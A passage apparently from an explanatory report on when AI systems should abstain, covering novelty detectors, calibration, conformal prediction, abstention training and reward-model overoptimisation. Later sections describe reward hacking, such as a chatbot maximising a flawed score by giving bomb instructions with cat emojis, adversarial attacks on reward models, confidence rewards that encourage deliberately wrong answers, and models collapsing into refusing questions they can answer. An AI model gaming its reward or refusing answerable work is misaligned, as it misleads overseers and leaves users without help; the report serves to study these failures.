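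An early improvement rescaled the raw scores and slightly altered each image, which widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the share of unfamiliar images missed fell from 34.7% to 4.3% when the threshold was set to keep 95% of familiar ones.

Softmax only compares the classes the model can choose from. Raw scores of 9 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" give "cat" a probability of 99.9%, even if the picture shows an airplane. A detector that flags low softmax probabilities can also wrongly flag a blurry photo of a small furry animal, which is hard to classify but ordinary.

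Adding "none of these" to the list of answers helps less than one might hope. Demir (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026) tested this on 5,314 legal questions. Each gives a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five options describes what the earlier case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 questions replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case. The table shows results for five of the ten models. The first three are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

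| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Picked a wrong option when none was right | Chose "none" when a right option was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to what a model did when the right answer was missing. The two most accurate models were practically tied, but one of them picked a wrong option much more often than the other. (The text-writing models were mostly cheap ones, running with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may do better.)

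Jev made the fewest wrong picks, mostly because it chose "none" so readily. A fairer measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problem case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. By this measure pplx-decider was better than Jev, at 0.89 against 0.78, and a cautious user could lower the probability at which it abstains. But at a threshold where pplx-decider wrongly abstained on 4.2% of the answerable questions, it would still catch only 57.7% of the unanswerable ones.

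### Distance in the internal representation

Just before its final step, a neural network has turned the input into a list of numbers, its internal representation. A distance detector checks whether this list is far from the lists that the training cases produced. The developer calculates the average list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the numbers vary together. For a new input with representation $z$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

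$$d_c^2 = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The detector flags an input if its distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold, which the developer can again set using ordinary cases. $\Sigma$ corrects for how much the training cases vary. If each case is a single number, an input 6 units from the average is three standard deviations away when the standard deviation is 2, but only one when it is 6.

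Distance-based detection fails when the network doesn't represent what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way, and the distance detector's AUROC for dogs was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A network trained to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs could likewise represent a rare lung disease in much the same way as one of those two.

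Much of the representation is also irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When the researchers kept only the most useful parts, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed examples of the unusual images to find those parts, and the parts that worked best for one collection of images made detection worse on others. So a hospital that tunes its detector on one unexpected disease may make it worse at detecting others.

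### Disagreement within an ensemble

Developers can also train several versions of a model, with different random starting values or different portions of the data, and see whether they agree. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes how this works for reward models. If $K$ versions give an output the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with mean $\bar r$, the uncertainty is their standard deviation

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

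The ensemble gives each output a range, $\bar r \pm \beta u$, where the developer chooses $\beta$. Its ranking of two essays counts as confident only if their ranges don't overlap. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, essay A averages 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and essay B averages 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The ensemble ranks A higher, but the ranking doesn't count as confident because the ranges, 6.5–7.5 and 5.6–6.8, overlap.

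Disagreement among models predicts mistakes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested an ensemble of five preference models, which predict the better of two responses, on 37,614 comparisons. The researchers sorted the comparisons into ten equal groups by how much the models disagreed. The ensemble's accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the group with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the group with the most, where guessing would give 50%. Even in the group with the least disagreement, the ensemble made about 300 mistakes. The test prompts were new but came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the result doesn't show how well disagreement predicts mistakes on a type of case the models never saw.

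Even retraining the same model can change its judgments. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way and found that they disagreed about the same pairs of responses, which a single model's score doesn't show.

Researchers have not found a method that works best everywhere. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles with several alternatives and found that the model's size and starting point mattered more than the method, and that larger models were more overconfident. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that existing methods generally beat random selection, but not consistently across datasets.

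An ensemble can't reveal mistakes that all its members share, like those the AI weather models had in common. (Agreement between separately built models can be better evidence, for reasons that come later.)

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to detect these inputs is to ask a chatbot how sure it is, which anyone can do without access to its probabilities or internal representation. But the same model produces the reply, which isn't guaranteed to match the model's accuracy. Language models' stated confidence depends more on how committed they are to an answer than on whether it is correct, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). This looks similar to human confidence, which also stays high when people go beyond their skill.

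### What a flag is worth

Suppose the hospital in the running example adds a novelty detector that catches 95% of rare cases and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. These rates are close to the best result from 2017. Among 10,000 cases, the detector will on average flag 47.5 of the 50 rare cases, miss the other 2.5, and wrongly flag 497.5 of the 9,950 ordinary ones. Only 8.7% of the 545 flagged cases will be rare.

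Most flags are false alarms because ordinary cases are much more common. If a crisis raised the share of rare cases from 0.5% to 10%, the same detector would raise 1,400 flags and 68% of them would be correct. It would also miss 50 rare cases, as many as there were in total before the crisis.

The detector is much worse at finding errors in general. If its flags are unrelated to whether the AI is right within each type of case, it will flag about 44 of the AI's 423 errors. The AI will be right on 92% of the flagged cases, so a doctor who checks a few dozen flags may reasonably start ignoring them, which would be a mistake because the rare errors are so harmful.

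### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)k = p(1+k) - k$$

This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%, and at 1,000 times it is 99.9%. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

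In the running example, $k$ is 1 for an ordinary case and 1,000 for a rare one. The person using the AI often doesn't know whether a case is ordinary or rare, so the right decision depends on the expected score across all the cases that look the same to them.

| Cases | Number | Share that are rare | AI is right | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no detector | 10,000 | 0.5% | 95.8% | −1.6 |
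| Flagged | 545 | 8.7% | 92.0% | −42.7 |
| Not flagged | 9,455 | 0.03% | 96.0% | +0.8 |

Without a detector, the hospital would do better never using the AI than always using it, even though the AI is right 95.8% of the time. With the detector, the hospital can use the AI on nearly 95% of cases and do better than it would without the AI. A detector can therefore be well worth having even if more than 90% of its flags are false alarms.

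The rule scores abstaining as 0, but abstaining usually has a downside because the patient still needs treatment. If abstaining earns $s$ points instead, the threshold for answering becomes $(k+s)/(1+k)$. With $k$ at 1,000 and $s$ at −200, for example, the threshold falls from 99.9% to about 80%. A human expert who is right in 85% of rare cases should then answer, while an AI that is right in 50% still shouldn't.

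Applying the rule also requires a reliable estimate of $p$ for the case at hand. When mistakes are very harmful, there will probably be too few rare cases to show that the system meets the threshold.

### Calibration on unfamiliar cases

The system's own confidence can be a poor estimate of $p$ in rare cases, even if it is calibrated. Calibrated confidence means that the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90%, but like accuracy, this is an average over a mix of cases. If the AI in the running example reported 96% confidence on every case, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because it is right 95.8% of the time, yet it would be right only half the time on rare cases.

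Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured how calibration changes on a new dataset. They trained a selector, a separate component that estimates the chance that a language model's answer to a trivia question is right. They adjusted its estimates on TriviaQA questions, then used it unchanged on another dataset, NQ-Open. The system showed an answer only if the estimate was above a set threshold.

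| Threshold | Right on TriviaQA | Right on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 83.8% | 54.3% |
| 85% | 88.7% | 66.2% |

The answers shown were right more often than the thresholds required on the familiar kind of question, but much less often than required on NQ-Open, where the system scored slightly worse than if it had never answered. Both datasets consist of short factual questions in English, so this was a mild change compared with encountering an unfamiliar disease.

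Some of the gap comes from grading. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed one, and a partial review found that this method had rejected many correct NQ-Open answers. After they corrected those, the score was too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than abstaining.

The selector still outperformed a simpler confidence filter. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, it ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. So the ranking carried over much better than the probabilities. A hospital that knows the correct answers for some cases of a new type could keep the ranking and use those cases to choose a new threshold, but it may have only a few if the type is rare.

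*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found similar evidence in a reward model that scores the individual steps of a solution. The model overestimated rewards on both familiar and unfamiliar sets of problems, but by more on the unfamiliar ones. Poor calibration on new tasks is not inevitable, though. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports a training method that improved reasoning models' calibration on several kinds of task they hadn't trained on. The models also gave fewer high-confidence answers on those tasks than models trained with earlier methods. These results are averages over whole benchmarks, not over rare types of case.

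### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are any good. It gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one. A developer who wants the right answer to be on the list at least 95% of the time would proceed as follows:

1. Collect $n$ cases with known answers that the system didn't train on.
2. For each case, calculate how badly the right answer fits, for example 1 minus the probability the system gave it.
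3. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. With 999 cases, this is the 950th.
4. For a new case, list every answer that fits at least that well.

If the new case comes from the same mix as the other 999, the misfit of its right answer is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 950. This proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities.

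Researchers have adapted the method to AI judges. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first makes a shortlist that probably contains the response people would prefer, then picks a single response only if a further statistical test supports it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and abstains if it is still uncertain. With high confidence, the judge's error rate on the verdicts it gives stays below a chosen limit.

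These guarantees are also averages. A 95% guarantee allows about 500 failures in 10,000 cases, so it could still hold if the list left out the right answer in all 50 rare cases and 450 ordinary ones. More generally, a 95% guarantee can hold even if the list leaves out the right answer in every case of a given type, as long as that type makes up less than 5% of all cases.

Terven and colleagues point out that some conformal methods guarantee a limit on wrong answers as a share of all cases, not of the cases the system answers. If the limit is 5% and the system answers only 10% of cases, half of its answers could be wrong.

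One remedy is to run the procedure separately for each type of case. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) notes that this version, called Mondrian conformal prediction, gives a guarantee for each group. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 cases of the rare type with known answers. With only 18, the procedure would need the 19th score in the ranking ($0.95 \times 19$, rounded up), which doesn't exist, so the system would have to list every possible answer. Even with 19, the success rate may fall short, because the guarantee is also an average over the sets of cases the developer might have collected. There is a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the true success rate with the set actually collected is below 90%.

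If only the proportions of known groups change, as when a crisis brings more rare cases, developers can adjust for the change. *CS-WCP* (2026) does this for AI judges when the new proportions are uncertain. It also warns that such a guarantee doesn't show that a judge is accurate or unbiased, and that users should treat a long list as an abstention. None of these methods covers a type of case that nobody thought to make a group for. *SHIFT-JEV* also reports that the guarantees can fail when the data change, unless someone checks them again.

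### Training models to abstain

Developers could train a model to abstain, which would make a separate detector less important. Ordinary training and testing often discourage abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that four long-standing benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. On a test with four options per question, a model would therefore score higher by guessing at random (25% on average) than by abstaining (0%). When another benchmark started taking off a point for each wrong answer, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

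Training in step-by-step reasoning can make AI models less reliable at abstaining when a question can't be answered. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, gave people and AI models questions that lacked necessary information, such as a school maths problem with one number removed. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. They also abstained less reliably than versions of the same models without reasoning training. The reasoning models often identified the gap in the first quarter of their written reasoning but answered anyway.

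Telling a model the stakes wasn't enough to make it abstain either, at least in 2025. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and that they could abstain. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The models almost never abstained at any penalty level, and as the penalty rose, they soon scored worse than if they had refused every question.

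Using the penalty in training can push a model to answer everything or nothing. Suppose a model gets half of its training questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 5% of the time, and that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4. The model averages −1.5 points per question if it answers everything, 0 if it refuses everything, and about +0.4 if it answers only the questions it is good at. Answering selectively is best, but training changes the model in small steps. Because most of the penalties come from the hard questions, the quickest way to raise the score is to make the model less likely to answer any question.

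*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the model may then get stuck. If it answers with probability $a$, the training signal on whether to answer is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but it weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average score rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

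Researchers saw a small language model stop answering questions it could answer. They selected 500 such questions, then trained the model on a mixture of easy and hard questions with a penalty for wrong answers. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering the 500 fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering. A larger model also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers designed the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and other teams have trained models with a penalty of 1 without a collapse.

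A model can also get stuck at the other extreme, where it always answers. A common training method samples several responses to each question and compares their scores. Terven and colleagues note that if the model answers every time, the penalty for answering lowers every score equally and so doesn't affect the comparison. A model that never tries abstaining therefore gets no signal that abstaining would have scored higher.

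The size of the penalty for wrong answers can decide whether a model ends up answering almost everything or almost nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model that got 70% of its grade-school maths problems right. By Chow's rule, answering everything breaks even at a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, probably because training also made it more accurate. At about 9, it ended up answering no more than 3% of problems.

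Che and colleagues recommend having the model always answer and report its confidence during training, and applying the abstention threshold only afterwards. This avoids the collapse, but *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some confidence rewards encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a model reporting confidence $c$ scores $-(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. If it has a 50% chance of getting a question right and honestly reports 50% confidence, it scores −0.25. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0% confidence, it scores 0. Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this, because the honest attempt then scores 0.25 on average.

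With a reward of this kind, the small model improved on every measure. With the threshold applied, it answered about 80% of the questions it was good at, up from 47%, and its accuracy and calibration rose. Tsvilodub and colleagues also had some success with a different reward, which discourages further reasoning once a model has worked out whether information is missing. It improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so neither experiment shows that a model trained to abstain on familiar kinds of hard question will also abstain on an unfamiliar kind.

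### Can an added estimate mark a model's limits?

These difficulties may have a deeper cause. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) argues that no uncertainty estimate added to a trained model can in general show where the model's knowledge ends. On this view, whether the data settle a question depends on which rules someone is willing to consider. A neural network that only approximates the data isn't bound to any rule, so neither an input's distance from the training data nor disagreement within an ensemble can show where the network's knowledge ends.

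Their main experiment uses the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, which makes ripples around a centre. They trained neural networks on 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre and tested them between 2.2 and 4 units away. Because the ripples repeat, 56.3% of the test points have the same value as some point inside the training region, so someone who knew the rule could read off the answers.

A program that searched simple formulas found the rule and predicted the points it determines almost exactly. An ensemble of six neural networks was badly wrong on all the distant points, and the disagreement among its members was only about a quarter as large as their error. Disagreement and distance also ranked the points backwards, because the points that the rule determines were on average farther from the training data than the others, and the networks disagreed about them more.

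The experiment shows less about detectors than it may seem to. The ranking was backwards as a guide to which points a better model could have answered. But someone relying on the neural networks needs to know where those networks are wrong. They were wrong on every distant point, so a distance detector that flagged all of those points would have been correct.

The program that found the formula also had advantages. The training data covered only 0.61 of a full ripple, so nothing in the data showed that the ripples repeat. The program's formula repeated because the program favored simple formulas and had the sine function on its list. When the researchers removed sine, the program returned a wrong formula without warning, although a person could have noticed that it fitted the data poorly.

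A smaller experiment with a different function supports their argument better. At unfamiliar distances, the networks' disagreement was only 9% of the size of their error, because they all continued the curve in a similar straight line. Anyone who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misled. This one example is enough to show that disagreement can't be relied on in general, and Li and colleagues' dog example shows the same for distance.

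Detectors can still help in particular settings, even if not in general. The preference models were less accurate where they disagreed more, pplx-decider's probabilities separated most answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the trivia selector let through fewer mistakes while answering more questions. Each detector had been tested against actual errors on a known kind of input, and anyone relying on it for a different kind needs to test it again.

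A tester can get some of that evidence by removing a known rare type from the training data, retraining the system, and counting how many of the system's errors on that type the detector flags. Repeating this with several types would show how much the results vary. If the detector caught 90% of the errors on one disease and 20% on another, a doctor whose patient is unlike any in the tests shouldn't be very reassured when the detector raises no flag.

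## Account for selection by the AI judge

When an AI judge picks which outputs people see, it changes how often they see unusual ones, even if the question was ordinary. Hospitals, by contrast, don't choose how often unusual patients arrive.

The simplest way to use a judge like this is best-of-n selection. A model writes n answers to the same question, an AI judge or reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This often gives better answers without further training. Training a model to maximise a reward model's score is a stronger form of selection, because the model gradually learns to write whatever scores well.

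Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score. A batch of n outputs contains at least one of these with probability $1 - 0.999^n$, and the judge then selects a bad output. The last column of the table gives the selected output's average quality, assuming that bad outputs have quality 0, the other outputs are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the judge ranks those others perfectly.

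| Outputs in the batch | Chance that a bad one wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Selecting from more candidates helps a lot at first, but beyond a certain batch size the errors outweigh the gains. The best batch size here is 31, roughly the square root of 1,000. If only one output in 100,000 were bad, the best size would be 316, so making this error a hundred times rarer allows only about ten times as many candidates. If a bad output were worth −10 instead of 0, the best size would be 9. Limiting the batch size is therefore useful, but the right limit depends on an error rate that developers usually don't know.

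*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves a more general version. If two reward models differ only in how good their top-scoring outputs really are, and this affects a share $\delta$ of outputs, then the average quality of the outputs they select from $n$ candidates can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ of the quality scale. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores, but a test that averages over all outputs gives that 1% almost no weight.

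The same effect makes these errors cheap to find. By the rule of three, a tester who labels random outputs needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. If the tester instead lets the judge pick the best of 1,000 three times and labels only the three winners, the chance is the same, because the judge has already moved the bad outputs to the top. Someone still has to generate and score 3,000 outputs, but that costs far less than 3,000 expert opinions. (This only finds errors that raise the score. If a judge wrongly gives low scores to good but unusual answers, they won't be among the winners.)

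### Low error can still allow high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask how accurate a reward model must be before developers can safely train another model to maximise its score. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat R$ the reward model's score and $D$ the mix of data it learned from. Its expected error is the average size of its mistakes on that mix, as a share of the range of true rewards:

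$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{|\hat R - R|}{\max R - \min R}\right]$$

A policy is a rule for how the trained model behaves. If $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward of policy $\pi$, its regret is

$$\frac{J_{\text{best}} - J(\pi)}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

so the best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

They prove two results that seem to conflict. If the data give every possible situation and action some probability, a low enough expected error guarantees that regret stays below any limit the developer chooses. But for any fixed level of expected error, some realistic data mixes allow a reward model to meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. They call this combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

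In an example from Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. The chatbot should refuse, but it could give a harmful answer in countless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, ordinary style | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
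| Harmful, with cat emojis | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The expected error is only 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. But a chatbot that maximises the score will always give the emoji answer, so its regret is 1.

The example also shows how the two results fit together. For the emoji answer to score as high as the refusal, the reward model's mistakes on those two answers must add up to at least 1. These mistakes add least to the expected error when they all fall on the emoji answer, where they add 0.001, so an expected error below 0.001 rules this failure out. But this threshold equals the emoji answer's share of the data. If that share were one in a billion, the expected error would have to be below one in a billion. Fluri and colleagues' general guarantee also requires the error to shrink in proportion to the share of the rarest pair of situation and action, and they show that nobody can relax this requirement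 by more than a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

Adding emoji answers to the data would fix this one style. But the shares of the data have to add up to 100%, so if there are 1,000 harmful styles, at least one makes up 0.1% of the data or less. More generally, no data mix is safe at an expected error of $\varepsilon$ if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that have no situations and actions in common.

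These worst-case results show that a reward model with a dangerous flaw could pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one. A real reward model might well recognise bomb instructions with emojis in them. Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and describes the results as only weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. But the attacks on Go programs show that a strong optimiser can find flaws that rarely appear in ordinary use.

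### Penalties and fresh labels

Developers usually try to prevent this by penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, typically the version they had before this stage of training. The standard penalty is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

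The penalty is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gives. Training maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times the penalty. The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives the three answers as often as they appear in the data, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the reward model gives the emoji answer a score of 1.1, that answer comes up only 0.45% of the time, so the penalty mostly fixes the problem. But with a score of 2, it comes up 97% of the time, even though the expected error rises only to 0.002. If the emoji answer were a thousand times rarer, a score of 2.7 would be enough to reach 97%, and the expected error would be less than 0.000003.

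So the penalty protects against small overestimates of rare outputs, but a large enough overestimate outweighs it while adding little to the expected error. Fluri and colleagues' results with a penalty follow the same pattern. If the reference model leaves room for improvement, an accurate enough reward model guarantees that training will improve on it. But at a fixed error and penalty, high regret is still possible when the reference model gives bad answers rarely enough. This is a problem because a well-behaved reference model rarely gives harmful answers. If developers also use it to generate the reward model's training data, that data will contain very few of them.

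Fresh labels can correct large overestimates. By the end of training in the example, 97% of the chatbot's answers to this question contain cat emojis, so anyone who rates twenty of them will notice. The developer can add those ratings to the reward model's data, retrain it, and continue training the chatbot. The mistake now makes up a large part of the expected error because the rare output has become common. Repeating this process during training also limits how long the chatbot learns from a wrong score.

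The number of rounds needed depends on what the reward model learns from each correction. If it learns that bomb instructions are harmful in any style, one round may be enough. If it only learns to give emojis lower scores, the chatbot can switch to another style, much as new attackers kept beating the Go program after nine rounds of defence. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that many reward models still generalise poorly to unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats, so developers shouldn't count on one round. New labels also don't help if the raters make the same mistake as the reward model.

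### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The damage from selection depends on how quickly overestimates become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward model's score as the sum of the output's true value $V$ and an error $X$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

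An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

People's heights are light-tailed and their wealth is heavy-tailed. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, they are probably both tall, but if they have a combined wealth of two billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Similarly, if the error in a score is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, a very high score is probably due to the error alone and is almost no evidence of the true value.

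Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL penalty, while being no better in truth than the reference model. To see why, take all the outputs that score above some high value $t$ and raise their total probability to $1/t$. The average score rises by about $t \times 1/t = 1$ or more. The penalty is roughly

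$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{t\,P(X>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty shrinks towards zero. The table gives the exact penalty for one tail of each kind.

| $t$ | Share of outputs scoring above $t$ after the change | Penalty if $P(X>t)=1/t^3$ (heavy) | Penalty if $P(X>t)=e^{-t}$ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
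| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same improvement for a smaller penalty by changing fewer outputs and making those more extreme. In the bottom row, 99.9% of its outputs come from the same mix as before, so a spot check of 100 outputs would probably find nothing wrong.

The outcome is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, it can rise without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

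The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Upper and lower limits on the reward would also rule out this kind of failure, but Kwa and colleagues warn that such limits cause other problems when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading system whose reward can't fall below a certain level gets no further penalty for losses beyond that level, and very large losses are the rare cases that matter most to its owner.

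Tails matter in a similar way for best-of-n selection. Gui and colleagues assume that errors are independent and that the true value has a maximum. Under these assumptions, the selected output keeps improving as n grows if the errors are normally distributed. Its quality levels off if the errors have an exponential tail, and with heavier tails it eventually becomes no better than a random output. This may happen only at a very large n. In simulations with one mildly heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512 candidates. Selection that works well with 500 candidates may therefore still fail with 50,000.

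### The tails of real reward models

The evidence on ordinary outputs is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with extremely high scores and found none extreme enough to be a problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes widely used open reward models as often looking light-tailed on familiar prompts.

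But optimisation can change the tail. In the same 2026 paper, the researchers trained a model to attack a reward model with token sequences that didn't have to make sense, and the scores developed a heavier upper tail. With a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The separate score levelled off instead with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which is harsher on large increases in the probability of particular outputs. A developer who measures the tail on ordinary outputs therefore can't assume it will stay the same during training.

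Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think it does in practice. In one of their examples, the judge scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on middling ones. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling outputs with large positive errors, and strong selection does no better than chance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed, but this example shows that selection can still stop helping.

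Real reward models often show another kind of dependence. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses to each of a large set of maths and coding problems. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly $n^*$ candidates, where

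$$\log n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

For example, if correct answers average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, this happens at about 90 candidates.

Yano and colleagues use the formula to decide when to stop generating answers. Without needing labels, their method fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stops once the number of candidates passes the estimated $n^*$. On problems where more candidates made the results worse, this was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used fewer samples. But it assumes that the judge gives correct answers higher scores on average, which may not be true for an unusual type of problem.

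### How often selection backfires

Gui and colleagues looked for failures in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. For one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. For three others, any selection made the results worse, by up to 17 points at 32 candidates.

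The researchers then used half of the labelled data to choose a limit on n wherever the top scores looked bad, and tested the limits on the other half. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points on average across all 65. An ordinary measure of how well each reward model ranked responses would have identified the risky combinations about as well, which supports using ordinary tests. With only 32 responses per prompt, the study provides little evidence about errors that affect one output in 1,000.

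The best amount of selection may also differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tried up to 1,024 candidates on maths, multiple-choice and general chatbot questions, and the true reward often rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Their method selects more cautiously when many of a prompt's scores bunch near the maximum. It generally did better than always selecting aggressively or always selecting cautiously.

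But developers can't tell from scores alone whether the top ones are deserved. Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the top scores, without any labels, to predict where a limit would help, and did no better than chance. Their measure was different from Hsu and colleagues', but the result suggests that developers should use at least some labelled outputs.

### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

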